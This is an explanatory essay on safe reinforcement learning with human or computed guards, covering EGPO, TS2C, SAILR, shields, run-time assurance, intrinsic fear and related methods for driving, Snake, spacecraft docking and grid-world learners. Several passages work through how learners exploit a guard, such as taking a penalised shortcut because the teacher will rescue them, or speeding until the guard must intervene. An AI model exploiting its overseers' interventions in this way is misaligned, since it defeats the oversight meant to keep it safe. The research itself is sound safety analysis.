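The EGPO learner hardly ever crashed in training, yet when it drove alone its safety cost was less than half that of its teacher, which had learned from penalised crashes. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a learner has to crash to learn not to. The learner's safety cost did rise from almost zero in training to 0.56 in the test, though the new roads may explain part of the increase. The learner did nearly as well when it learned from takeovers alone, without any task reward. It reached its destination slightly less often, and the difference in safety cost was smaller than the spread between runs.

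The rule-based guard stepped in only when the car came too close to another vehicle or to the edge of the road. Its learner had a higher safety cost and a much lower success rate, even though the extra experience near danger might have made it safer. Peng and colleagues blame the rules, which can't list every dangerous situation. Behaviour cloning had the lowest safety cost of all, partly because its car drove at only 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO's.

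One small experiment with a human guard fits the worry better. On a single map, EGPO trained for 15,000 steps with a total safety cost of about 6. A version of SAC with a limit on crashes trained without a guard for 185,000 steps, with a total safety cost of about 450. Driving alone afterwards, the guarded learner had a safety cost of 0.12 per episode and the unguarded one 0.06. However, the guarded learner's figure has a standard deviation of 0.325, and the unguarded learner trained on 12 times as much data.

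### Judging the outcome instead of the action

A guard that rejects unfamiliar actions also rejects improvements. Xue and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a slow vehicle. The learner wants to overtake, while the cautious teacher would stay behind. A guard that compares actions sees a disagreement and takes over every time, so the data never contain a completed overtaking manoeuvre. In their formula, such a guard takes over when

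E[log π_s(a | s)] < τ, with a drawn from the teacher's policy

The left side is the average log-probability that the learner's policy π_s gives to the teacher's actions, and τ is a threshold. Their own method, Teacher-Student Shared Control or TS2C, compares values instead. The teacher takes over when

V_t(s) − E[Q_t(s, a)] > τ, with a drawn from the learner's policy

V_t(s) is the teacher's estimate of the return if it drives from state s onward. Q_t(s, a) is its estimate if the learner takes action a in state s and the teacher drives from then on. For example, if the estimated return from overtaking is high, the teacher lets the learner overtake.

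Both values assume that the teacher will be driving a moment later. By this measure, a drift towards the verge does little harm if the teacher could easily correct it. The guard therefore lets the learner get closer to danger, which widens coverage. However, a move that passes the test may be safe only with the teacher on board.

Xue and colleagues bound the guarded mixture's return, J_b, relative to the teacher's return, J_t. In both results, β is a takeover rate between 0 and 1, weighted toward states where teacher and learner disagree more.

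| Takeover rule | Bound | Order in the discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of action | J_b is within √2 · (1 − β) · R_max · √(H − τ) / (1 − γ)² of J_t | 1 / (1 − γ)² |
| Difference of value | J_b is at least J_t − (1 − β) · τ / (1 − γ) | 1 / (1 − γ) |

R_max is the largest reward for one step, and H measures how random the teacher's actions are. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor multiplies the first bound by 10,000 and the second by 100. The two thresholds measure different things, so this doesn't make the second bound 100 times tighter. But if the designers raise γ to 0.999, so that the learner plans ten times as far ahead, the first bound grows a hundredfold and the second tenfold. The first bound also limits how much better than its teacher the mixture can do, which is the overtaking problem in mathematical form, while the second only guarantees a minimum level of performance.

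Safety can suffer when the learner outperforms its teacher. If w is the weight on safety cost when the teacher compares values, the mixture's cost is at most the teacher's cost plus

[(1 − β) · τ / (1 − γ) + J_b − J_t] / w

With w = 1, a mixture that earns 10 more than the teacher can also have 10 more units of safety cost without breaking the bound.

In MetaDrive, TS2C learners outperformed mediocre and poor teachers, while EGPO learners stayed close to the teacher's level. TS2C's takeover rate also fell quickly, but EGPO's remained high. On a simulated pendulum with a single control, where the right action is never far from the teacher's, EGPO did best. The driving charts show reward and success in unguarded tests but crashes only in training, so they don't show how safely the learner drives alone.

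The teacher can also take over when measured danger passes a threshold. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to lane changes on a simulated motorway. Its safety cost depends on the gap to other cars, measured in seconds of travel. If the minimum gap is two seconds, a gap of half a second has a safety cost of 0.75. The threshold for a takeover adapts to the learner's recent record, so a safer learner gets more freedom. Compared with a version of PPO that limits safety cost, the method had a 75 per cent lower crash ratio and a 6.9 per cent higher average speed. As the guard loosens, more of the learner's own driving enters the data, but by then the learner has already become careful.

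### When a small average hides a crash

The theorem that bears most directly on coverage is Theorem 3.2 of Xue and colleagues. Let d_b(s) be the share of discounted time that the guarded mixture spends in state s, and d_s(s) the share that the learner would spend there alone. The distance between the two distributions is the sum of |d_b(s) − d_s(s)| over all states. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they have no state in common. The theorem states that

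distance ≤ β · γ / (1 − γ) · D

where D is the average difference between the teacher's and the learner's action probabilities, also on a scale from 0 to 2.

Xue and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 and set their thresholds to keep the average takeover rate below 5 per cent. Suppose that β is 0.05 and that D is 0.4, a moderate disagreement. The bound is then

0.05 × 99 × 0.4 = 1.98

The largest possible distance is 2, so the theorem rules out almost nothing. The two distributions may be close, but the theorem can't show it. β would have to be about half a per cent to bring the bound down to 0.2 with the same disagreement.

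The weighting in β makes the problem worse. Multiplying β by D gives the disagreement at takeovers, averaged over all steps. If the teacher takes over at 5 per cent of steps and disagrees completely with the learner each time, the product is 0.1 and the bound is 9.9. A companion theorem limits how far the learner's return can differ from the mixture's. With β = 0.05 and D = 0.4, it allows a difference of 200 times the largest reward, but if rewards are never negative, the largest possible return is only 100 times that reward.

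A much smaller bound would still not rule out crashes, because the distance adds up differences over all states without weighting them by how bad each state is. A learner driving alone might hit a traffic cone at step 100 of every episode, with the contact lasting one time step, and otherwise drive exactly as the mixture does. That step makes up 0.01 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0037, of the learner's discounted state distribution. The distance is twice this, about 0.007 out of a possible 2, even though the learner crashes in every episode. The guarded data contain no crash, so the coverage ratio at the crash is infinite.

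Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, a preprint from October 2026, has a bound that charges for such cases separately. It concerns systems that learn to predict their environment from data collected under one policy and then plan with another. For returns between 0 and 1, the error in the predicted value of the new policy is at most

δ(c) + √(½ · ln 2 · c · k)

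Here k is the prediction error on the training distribution, in bits per episode, and c is a cut-off. A course of events counts as poorly covered if the new policy reaches it more than c times as often as the training policy did, and δ(c) is the probability of entering one. With k = 0.001, c = 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.01 + 0.059, or about 0.07. If c is raised to 100, fewer courses of events count as poorly covered in the first term, but the second term rises to 0.19. Suwandi proves that neither term can be dropped.

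For the learner that always hits the cone, δ is 1, so the bound rightly guarantees nothing. The theorem covers learned predictors, not value networks trained under a guard, so its numbers don't carry over. But the probability of entering uncovered territory is more useful here than an average distance, and a guarded experiment can estimate it. A guarded drive is the same as an unguarded one until the first takeover. If engineers stop the training and count the guarded episodes that contain a takeover, they can therefore estimate how often the learner alone would have gone beyond what the guard permits.

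By that measure, a takeover rate of 5 per cent is high. If each step had an independent 5 per cent chance of a takeover, fewer than 1 in 100 drives of 100 steps would have none. Real takeovers tend to come in runs, so more drives have none.

### Taking over where the values are least known

TS2C depends on estimates of the teacher's values, which also come from limited data. Before guarded training starts, the teacher drives for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions, so that it visits more states. Ten value networks, each with different random initial weights, learn from this driving. The teacher then takes over if the average value gap exceeds 1.2, or if the variance of the ten estimates for the learner's action exceeds 2.5.

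The variance rule protects the car when the guard's value estimates are unreliable. In a place the teacher never visited, a single network might return a high value for steering into a ditch, and the guard would let the learner carry on. Ten networks are likely to return different values, and a wide spread signals that the estimates are unreliable. The protection isn't complete, because networks trained on the same data can also return similar wrong values.

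But the rule also keeps the learner from trying its own action where a trial would be most informative. In the published algorithm, the ten networks stop learning after the teacher's initial driving, so they keep disagreeing about the same places throughout training, however well the learner comes to drive. The learner receives a penalty of 1 for the step before any takeover, whether the teacher saw danger or the networks merely disagreed. Its data therefore make unfamiliar places look bad, an error on the side of caution. Once the teacher and the ten networks are removed, nothing warns the learner that it has entered unfamiliar territory.

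This trade-off is sensible for training on a real road, where a learner shouldn't test its guesses by driving into a ditch. In MetaDrive, the variance rule seems to have neither helped nor hurt much. Xue and colleagues found that changing its threshold hardly affected performance, whereas the penalty for takeovers and the use of several networks did affect it.

The size of the takeover penalty matters because TS2C's learner values its actions as if the teacher will go on helping: its update takes the next action from the guarded mixture of learner and teacher. Suppose the next state is worth 50 either way and γ is 0.99. Staying in the lane earns a reward of 1, for a total value of 1 + 49.5 = 50.5. A shortcut along the verge earns 3 but triggers a takeover, with a penalty of 1, for a total of 3 − 1 + 49.5 = 51.5. The learner therefore chooses the shortcut, which is harmless while the teacher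 can take over but may be fatal once the teacher is gone.

### Learning never to cross the boundary

A learner that has learned never to cross the guard's boundary doesn't need values for the states beyond it, just as a driver who never goes over a cliff doesn't need to know how bad the fall would be. If this reply holds, the lack of data about those states is harmless.

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, turned the idea into a method called SAILR, with a guarantee for the learner alone. Their guard has a backup policy μ, such as braking to a halt, and an estimate F(s, a) of the discounted probability of failure if the learner takes action a and the backup policy drives from then on. The guard blocks the action when

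F(s, a) − F(s, μ) > τ

The difference, called the advantage, measures how much riskier the learner's action is than the backup's. If the car is already in too much trouble for the backup policy to help, the difference is close to zero and the guard lets the learner try.

After a takeover, the backup policy drives the real car to safety, but the learner's record of the episode ends at the takeover with a reward of −1. Ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the learner can't gain from being rescued, unlike in the shortcut example. The value network also doesn't have to extrapolate beyond the boundary, because every blocked action leads to the same final state in the learner's altered environment.

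Once the guard is gone, the learner's discounted probability of failure is at most

F(start, μ) + (σ + τ) / (1 − γ) + ρ

The guarantee rests on these conditions:

- The designers know which states are unsafe. The car can't return from them and earns no reward there.
- The backup policy is safe from the starting point, though it need not be safe everywhere.
- The guard's estimate F doesn't understate the risk by more than σ in any one step.
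- Wherever the guard blocks one action, it permits another.
- The learner's return in the altered world is within ρ of the best possible.

Suppose that the backup policy fails in 1 per cent of drives, σ and τ add up to 0.0001, γ is 0.99 and ρ is 0.05. The learner's failure probability is then at most 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.05, or 7 per cent. But a ρ of 0.05 is demanding, because the highest possible return is 100. A learner within 1 per cent of the best return can have a ρ of up to 1, and the guarantee then does not rule out failure on every drive.

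A heavier penalty helps because the last term is ρ divided by the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 100, a ρ of 1 adds only 0.01. But a heavier penalty also weakens the guarantee on performance. The learner may do worse than a better policy by an amount proportional to how often the guard would have blocked that policy, and the heavier penalty roughly doubles the constant of proportionality, from 101 to 200.

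The condition that some action is always permitted is easy to overlook. Suppose a car earns a reward of 1 per step for speeding and 0.1 per step for driving slowly. After 20 steps of speeding, it is so close to a wall that the guard blocks every action. With γ = 0.99, speeding is worth 18.2 minus 0.8 for the discounted penalty of 1, or 17.4, while driving slowly forever is worth 10. The best policy in the altered world is therefore to speed until the guard takes over. If the guard had acted earlier, while braking still worked, the learner would have had a permitted action worth at least 0, compared with −1 for a blocked one, and it would have learned to brake.

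Wagener and colleagues probably ran into this problem in an experiment with a simulated running robot. The robot earned reward for speed, and one part of its body had to stay within a certain range of heights. One guard used a simple forecast of the height just after the proposed action. It prevented every violation in training, but its learner was consistently unsafe without it. The researchers think this probably happened because the guard left some states without a permitted action. Learners trained with other guards, which planned several steps ahead, were safe on their own.

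The researchers therefore could not tell from a perfect training record how the learner would behave alone. But a better boundary fixed the problem without any data from beyond it. This supports the reply, because at least in this simulation, learners could do without the missing values once the guard intervened early enough.

### Emergency stops

A guard may only be able to stop the learner, with no backup policy to show it what to do instead. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, study what a learner with no task reward can find out from these stops.

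Pronovost and colleagues describe each policy by the share of time it spends on every state-action pair. Together, these distributions form a many-sided solid, and the policies with the fewest stops form one of its faces. The face can be a single point if the guard stops the learner whenever it departs from the one best policy. But if the guard objects only to one bad action in one bad state, the face is large and contains many policies that avoid every stop without doing the job. They prove that no rule for picking one policy from such a face is right for every task.

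Their example is a simulated spacecraft that has to land, with a guard that stops it when it descends too fast near the ground. When a learner was trained only to avoid these stops, it learned to stay away from the ground. It had learned the boundary and was safe, but it was useless as a lander. The reply therefore addresses safety but leaves open whether the learner can do its task.

Pronovost and colleagues add a prior policy π_0, usually a rough imitation of an expert. At each step the learner loses 1 for a stop and also loses

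ω · KL(π ‖ π_0)

which grows as its policy π moves away from the prior, with ω setting the strength. The spacecraft then learned to land. The method also coped with stops that came a fixed number of steps late, while learning from stops alone got worse. The prior has to contain information about the task, though. When the researchers used a prior that had itself learned only from stops, and succeeded in nearly half of its attempts, further training brought no real improvement. All the guards in these experiments were programs, so the results with late stops only approximate what a slow human would do.

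The analysis, like SAILR, depends on looking ahead. An action that doesn't itself trigger a stop can still lead to a state where a stop is unavoidable, so a learner has to avoid such actions too. Value learning can spread the penalty for a stop back to these earlier actions, but only if the data contain enough of the sequences that end in a stop.

### After the boundary

The reply fails whenever the learner still crosses the boundary, perhaps because it learned the boundary imperfectly. A learner that crosses once in 10,000 steps looks almost perfect, but over a drive of 1,000 steps it has a 9.5 per cent chance of crossing at least once. The learner also gets the fewest takeovers to correct these last mistakes.

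The guard can also be wrong. SAILR's guarantee divides the guard's error by 1 − γ, which magnifies small errors. If the estimate F is within 0.001 of one that never understates the risk, the permitted failure probability can still rise by almost 0.2. EGPO's theorem starts from the teacher's own failure rate. When Peng and colleagues replaced their teacher with weaker ones that succeeded in 60 or 30 per cent of test drives, safety costs in training rose and the learner's return fell.

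Disturbances can push a car over the line even if every action was permitted. SAILR's guarantee averages over everything the environment does, so it covers gusts of wind that are as frequent and as strong after training as during it, but not stronger gusts or a road that is wet for the first time. On a wet road the safe boundary lies further from the verge. A guard that measured the grip would move the boundary, but the learner has only the old one. EGPO's test on 50 new roads doesn't address this, because it changed the layouts and kept the physics the same.

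The outcome of a crossing depends on whether the learner can recover, so the missing values matter here too. With the 9.5 per cent chance of crossing, about 1 per cent of drives end in failure if the learner recovers nine times out of ten, and 8.6 per cent if it recovers once in ten. EGPO and TS2C keep the teacher's driving after a takeover in the data, so their learners have some examples of how to get back. SAILR removes the rescue from the learner's record, and an emergency stop ends the episode before any rescue can happen.

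## What shielded agents do when the guard is removed

A learner trained with a guard may fail alone because of the guard or because the task is hard. To tell which, researchers can train the same kind of learner with and without a guard, then test both without one. Three studies from 2022 made this comparison with computed guards in a video game, simulated spacecraft docking and small grid worlds. In the game, learners trained with a guard did clearly worse alone than those trained without one. In the other two, the outcome depended on how heavily the learner was penalized for its mistakes and how suddenly the guard was removed.

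### Two-player Snake

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, used a version of Snake in which two snakes share a map of corridors. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour first, or by cutting the other snake off so that it crashes. If their heads collide, the game is a tie. The learner steers one snake and a trained program steers the other.

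The learner has a choice only at crossings. While its snake moves along a corridor, the shield calculates the risk of each exit from the next crossing. It works through the moves that both snakes could make over the following 15 steps, and weights the opponent's moves by their probability. The risk of an exit is the probability of a collision within those steps if the learner makes the safest choice at every later crossing. The shield blocks an exit if its risk exceeds a threshold λ. If every exit exceeds the threshold, the shield leaves the safest one open.

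Suppose the opponent turns left with probability 0.3. If the learner goes north, a left turn traps it, so the risk is 0.3. If it goes east, a left turn leads to a collision in 2 cases out of 100, so the risk is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006. A strict shield with λ = 0.01 blocks north and allows east, while a lax one with λ = 0.5 allows both. East is this safe only if the learner keeps choosing well afterwards, so the shield's risk estimates, like the teacher's values in TS2C, depend on help that the learner won't have once the shield is removed.

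Könighofer and colleagues trained four learners for 270,000 steps each. One had no shield and one had the strict shield. The other two had shields, one strict and one lax, that also gave the learner a penalty of −100 for every blocked exit, whether or not the learner would have chosen it. The game's own reward was +10 for an apple, +100 for a win, −100 for a loss and −50 for a tie. This reward encouraged learners to cut the opponent off, which meant getting dangerously close. Each learner then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one. The last column in the table shows the difference between the two.

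| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with the strict shield | Wins lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 43 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 208 |
| Strict shield and penalty | 776 | 919 | 143 |
| Lax shield and penalty | 741 | 925 | 184 |

With the shield on, all four learners played about equally well. The strict shield prevented all collision losses, so a snake could lose only by reaching the apples too slowly. The learners therefore differed mainly in how well they avoided collisions on their own, and the one trained without a shield did this best. During training, however, every shielded learner earned more reward than the unshielded one. Engineers who looked only at the training results would have picked the wrong learner to release without a shield.

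This is strong evidence that a guard can leave a learner worse off. A learner behind a plain shield never collides, so it never gets the −100 that would lower the value of a dangerous exit. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, such an exit can then look like a safe alternative. The difference of 172 wins between the first two rows is far too large to be luck in 1,000 games. Another training run might give a different result, though, and the researchers mention no repeats. Their closest test to a repeat used a more cautious learner on another map, with more reward for apples and none for cutting the opponent off. There too, the learner trained without a shield had the fewest collisions when playing without one.

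### Why a penalty for blocked moves only partly helped

The penalty recovered 78 of the 172 missing wins with the strict shield and 43 with the lax one. In the experiment with the cautious learner, the penalty also reduced collisions markedly with the strict shield, but not with the lax one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalty may come at the wrong point. An unshielded learner receives −100 when it collides, while the shield penalises an exit that might lead to a collision several moves later. The shielded learner then has to learn what was wrong with a move without experiencing its bad result.

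The size of the penalty may also matter. If the penalty for a collision is 100, an exit with a 2 per cent risk of collision has an expected penalty of about 2. The strict shield penalises that exit by 100, the same as one that leads straight into the other snake. The learner finds out which exits the shield blocks but not which of them is worst, as with PVP's fixed label of −1.

A lax shield exposes its learner to more real danger. The learner could take an exit with a 40 per cent risk, crash and experience the real consequences, so its data could include collisions that the strict shield would have prevented. Yet once the shields were removed, it won 35 fewer games than the learner trained with the strict shield and the penalty. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign here that a looser guard makes a learner safer. The lax shield also marks fewer exits as bad, and the loss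 of those warnings may have outweighed the extra experience.

### Docking with and without a guard

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) made a much larger comparison in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. "Run time assurance" is an engineering term for a guard that checks each action and changes any that are unsafe. The researchers trained 880 learners in 88 set-ups. The ten learners in each set-up differed only in their random starting numbers, or seeds. Every trained learner was tested 100 times, with the guard on and with it off.

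One task was to keep a pendulum upright, and the other two were to dock a spacecraft, once in two dimensions and once in three. The craft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The guard enforced a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

Hamilton and colleagues call a learner dependent if its return and success rate drop significantly once the guard is off, though they set no numerical threshold. They conclude that learners "sometimes" become dependent, but give no overall rate. The clearest case they discuss is a two-dimensional docking task using PPO, a standard algorithm that learns only from actions taken by its current policy. The guard simulated a backup controller's path and handed control to that controller if the learner's action would have made the path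 unsafe.

| Training | Success with guard | Success alone | Steps over the limit per test, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 |
| No guard, penalty for speeding | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Guard | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| Guard, penalty for takeovers | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
| Guard, its actions recorded as the learner's | 0.02 | 0 | 90 |

A drop in success when the guard is removed shows that a learner needs a guard, but not that the guard caused the need. In the third row, success falls from 92 to 34 per cent without the guard. It falls almost as far, from 73 to 27 per cent, for the learners in the first row, which trained without one.

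The column for learners acting alone gives a fairer comparison. Without a penalty for speeding, learners broke the speed limit for about 145 steps per test, whether they had trained with or without a guard. Those trained without one had plenty of experience of speeding, but nothing in their reward marked it as bad. Adding a penalty almost eliminated speeding. In this task, then, the learners sped because they weren't penalized for it, and letting them into the forbidden states did not help by itself.

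### When a penalty for takeovers works

Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a guard and penalising violations or, where training has to be safe, penalising takeovers. The table shows that a takeover penalty does not always work, but it worked well with another guard, which used a boundary written down in advance. Once that guard was removed, learners trained with it and the penalty docked in 89 per cent of tests and broke the speed limit for about one step per test. Those trained with the guard but no penalty docked in 83 per cent of tests and broke the limit for 155 steps per test. In the same comparison, learners trained without a guard but penalised for speeding docked in only 68 per cent of tests.

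The penalty for each step under the guard's control was only 0.001, whereas the penalty for each step over the speed limit was at least 0.1. In the set-up from the table, the penalised learners still let the guard take over for 108 steps per test. Their takeover penalties totalled about 0.11 per test, which was small compared with the reward of roughly 2 for a successful docking. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of a larger penalty for later work.

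The published returns suggest one reason the same small penalty worked with the other guard. With that guard on, learners that had trained without a penalty had an average return of −22.5 and 242 takeover steps. That return is about the total penalty for 242 steps of speeding, so the guard apparently slowed the craft only after it had exceeded the limit. In the set-up from the table, the corresponding return was +2.0, so the guard must have prevented nearly all speeding. If the speeding penalty also applied during guarded training, as the list of rewards suggests, learners with the other guard would have received it regularly, while those in the set-up from the table would have received it rarely, if at all.

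That can't be the whole explanation, though it would fit the worry about guards. Hamilton and colleagues also tested guards that make the smallest correction needed instead of handing over to a backup. Judging by the returns, these guards also let the craft exceed the limit in two dimensions. Penalised learners trained with them still exceeded the limit for about 150 steps per test when the guard was removed.

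In the last row of the table, the guard's correction replaces the learner's action in the record, so the data contain neither the blocked action nor any sign that the learner chose badly. PPO learners trained this way never docked without the guard. On the pendulum they lasted the full 200 steps with the guard but an average of 65 without it, while learners in the other PPO set-ups lasted all 200 without it. SAC, an off-policy algorithm, did not have this problem on the pendulum. Recording both actions, as PVP does, preserves this information.

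A guard can also keep learners from reaching the goal during training. In three-dimensional docking, one of the guards intervened almost constantly. Learners trained without a guard but with a penalty for speeding docked in 80 per cent of tests on their own, but in only 3 per cent with that guard on. Learners trained with the guard never docked without it. Their training data lacked successful dockings as well as dangerous approaches.

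### How much is chance

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that dependence is partly a matter of chance, arising with some random seeds but not others. They cite the larger spread of results in the dependent groups, but for success rates that spread is weak evidence. They report a standard deviation of 0.47 where 34 per cent of tests succeed. Individual test results would have that standard deviation whether every learner succeeded a third of the time or a third of the learners always succeeded.

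Their unguarded learners show more clearly how much results vary by chance. For each type of guard, they trained a new group of ten learners without any guard, so the type of guard should have made no difference to these groups. In two-dimensional docking, the four groups' success rates were 20, 27, 37 and 47 per cent. A difference of 20 points between two set-ups may therefore be due to chance, even with ten learners in each. The difference between 1 and 148 steps of speeding is much harder to attribute to chance. The variation between groups also makes the results from single training runs in Snake look less reliable than the 1,000 test games suggest.

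Nearly all the useful docking evidence comes from PPO, because SAC learners hardly ever docked, with or without a guard. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this partly to a reward that its designers had chosen with PPO in mind. They found dependence on the guard more often with PPO than with SAC. Methods such as PVP and HACO may therefore be less prone to it, since they build on off-policy algorithms like SAC. But the pendulum task, where SAC did learn, was too easy to provide much evidence.

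### Fading the shield out

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, compared removing a shield suddenly with removing it gradually in six grid worlds where the learner can't see everything. In one, the learner has to find the exit from a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it is. The shield keeps a list of all the positions the learner could occupy and blocks any action that might lead from one of them to a trap or a dead end. This requires knowing which moves are possible, but not how probable they are.

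The learners used REINFORCE, an algorithm that directly adjusts the policy using the results of whole episodes. Some had the shield for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes and trained without it for the rest. For others, the shield acted with a probability p that fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six tasks.

| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
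|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Faded out | 27 | 5 |

The shield allowed no violations while it was fully on, so all 1,867 in the third row must come from the last 4,000 episodes. That is 47 per cent of those episodes, compared with 63 per cent for learners that never had a shield. The learners had picked up some good habits in a thousand safe episodes, but not enough to keep them out of the traps.

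Fading seems to have worked far better. When p is 0.9, the shield lets through one unsafe choice in ten, and the learner receives the negative reward for it. Carr and colleagues introduced the method so that learners would stop relying on the shield. On this account, a small number of failures, 27 in 5,000 episodes, was enough to supply the missing values. That number is low partly because the shield was still preventing violations some of the time, so the 5 violations after learning are better evidence that fading worked.

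The grid-world learners went on training after both kinds of removal, so neither kind tests the policy exactly as the shield left it. In Snake, learning had ended before the unshielded games. This difference may explain why a shield that disappeared suddenly still halved the violations after learning, from 1,023 to 502, while the Snake learners did worse than those that never had a shield. The grid-world learners could learn what they had missed by making mistakes, but nobody would allow a car to learn that way on a public road.

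The shield also improved coverage of the states that mattered for the task. In the maze of traps, a learner that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps. With a shield, it survives and reaches the exit in about 47 steps. In another task, where the learner must escape a faster robot, random moves reach the door in about 1 per cent of episodes without a shield and 8 per cent with one. These learners get little or no positive reward until they reach the goal, so a shield that removes the traps from the data also adds the first examples of success. Snake rewards every apple, so its unshielded learner needed this help less.

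### From computed shields to people

All these guards are programs that have a model of the task and apply the same rule at every step. A learner may find their boundaries easier to learn than a person's, so the results could understate the problem with human guards. The results could also overstate it, because data from human takeovers contain rescues that a learner can copy, while the shields in Snake and the grid worlds only removed options and left the learner to pick another.

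The learners in these experiments also had a true reward for their task. It helped them, since even a shielded Snake learner got −100 for losing the race for the apples, but it also encouraged risk, because the reckless Snake learner earned its largest reward by moving close to the opponent. PVP's learner has no reward that encourages risk, but no penalty for a crash either. We can't tell from Snake which difference would matter more in a car that learns only from takeovers.

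Finally, all these tests took place in simulation, where collisions do no harm and it is easy to run a thousand test games. The simulators also kept the same rules after the guard was removed. This makes the comparisons clean, but the tests leave out wet roads, worn brakes and any other changes between training and use.

### Learners that forget

Letting the learner make mistakes and penalising them heavily, instead of using a guard, has its own weakness, because a learner that stops making a mistake also stops seeing examples of it. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting cycle. As the learner improves, catastrophes make up a shrinking share of its training data. Later updates overwrite what the network had learned about them, and the policy drifts back towards the old mistakes until the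 next catastrophe. A larger penalty doesn't break the cycle, because no update can use the penalty once the old episodes have left the replay buffer.

One demonstration used a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a slope at a position between 0 and 1 and moves left or right by 0.01 at a time, plus some random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, but a player who goes past 1 falls off. The simple solution is to move right below some threshold and left above it. The DQN learner soon found a good policy of this kind, but with further training it collapsed into always moving right, because moving right had brought more reward everywhere short of the edge. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, the learner also kept failing at a constant rate.

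Saunders and colleagues found something similar in Atari games. After a person had blocked catastrophic actions for about four hours, a classifier called the Blocker learned to imitate the person's decisions and guarded the learner for the rest of its training. For comparison, they removed the blocking after the human phase and relied on penalties alone. In Pong, catastrophes became rare but never stopped, even though the penalty was larger than the best total score the learner could achieve. With the Blocker in place, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where catastrophes were more varied, the scheme made them about 50 times rarer but did not eliminate them.

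The blocked learner still tried to enter the forbidden strip in Pong, and these attempts are the evidence that forgetting was to blame. The table shows its attempts per episode, with and without further learning and with and without randomness in its choices.

| Choice of action | Learning continues | Learning frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Random, weighted by the policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

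Removing the randomness from the agent's choices while it was still learning increased its attempts at forbidden actions, which would not have happened if randomness had caused them. Only freezing the network lowered the rate. In a learner that had already mastered the game, the probability of a forbidden action kept swinging between one in a billion and three in ten.

Engineers who release a frozen copy of a learner need to test that particular copy, because one copy may avoid the danger almost perfectly while another from slightly later in the same training run heads straight for it. Freezing prevents further forgetting, but it can't supply a value that the learner never had. A learner that was once safe without the guard and later fails has forgotten something, whereas one that was never safe without it may have lacked the data from the start.

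### Keeping the memory of danger separate

Lipton and colleagues tried the simplest fix, replaying catastrophic states more often, and it didn't help. PVP's balanced sampling may fail too, since it keeps takeovers in every training batch for much the same reason. But PVP's labels may work better, because a person usually takes over some way before a crash, and Lipton and colleagues concluded that the learner needs to know about the approach to a catastrophe as well as the catastrophe itself.

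Their own remedy is a second network, the fear model F(s), which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. It has its own stores of dangerous and safe states and draws half of each training batch from each, so it keeps seeing danger however rare it becomes. The target for the value function is then

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

where λ is now the strength of the fear. In Adventure Seeker λ was 40. A state with an estimated 50 per cent chance of leading to a fall therefore lowered the target by 20, while the reward for a single step was never more than 1. Learners with the fear model stopped falling off within 14 training runs.

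The fear model has to predict failure early enough for the learner to avoid it. On Cart-Pole, a model that covered only the last five steps before a failure sometimes flagged danger too late to save the pole. Covering twenty steps worked better. Lipton and colleagues report that the fear model raised the reward on three Atari games, but on one of them, Seaquest, the learner died about as often as before. They suggest that it may have found a way of playing that earned enough extra points to make up for the deaths.

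They also prove that fear reduces reward only slightly if the best policy rarely enters dangerous states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the average reward per step falls by at most λ · ε, where λ is the strength of the fear and ε is the share of time the best policy spends in danger. If ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 for λ = 0.5, the value used in the Atari games, but the limit rises to 0.4 for λ = 40. A fear strong enough to prevent every fall can therefore greatly reduce reward in a task that requires some risk, such as overtaking.

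The fear model and the Blocker both store what is dangerous in a network that the learner's own updates can't overwrite. The fear model needs examples of real catastrophes, while the Blocker needs only attempts that a person has stopped. In Pong, about 120 such attempts were enough, and a beginner, which blundered constantly, supplied them in four hours. Saunders and colleagues calculate that an already careful learner, making one attempt in 100,000 observations, would have needed a person to watch for 110 days.

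## A campus vehicle trained on the road under human supervision

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, trained an unmanned ground vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University in China, using a driver's takeovers and no reward. Their method, H-DSAC, is a version of PVP. In a simulator, a learner trained with H-DSAC crashed less often when driving alone than one trained without a guard, which is evidence against a strong form of the worry that guarded training leaves a learner unsafe on its own. The road trial shows that such training is practical, but it provides little evidence about what the vehicle would do in situations its driver never allowed.

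### What a takeover left in the record in 2018

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, a takeover cut off the reward for forward speed. If each step earns a reward of 1, then with the discount factor of 0.9, driving on without end is worth 10, driving with ten steps left before a takeover is worth 6.5, and driving with one step left is worth 1. The value therefore fell with each step towards danger, although nobody had labelled those steps as dangerous. In the lane example for PVP, by contrast, moving to the edge scored slightly higher than staying in the middle.

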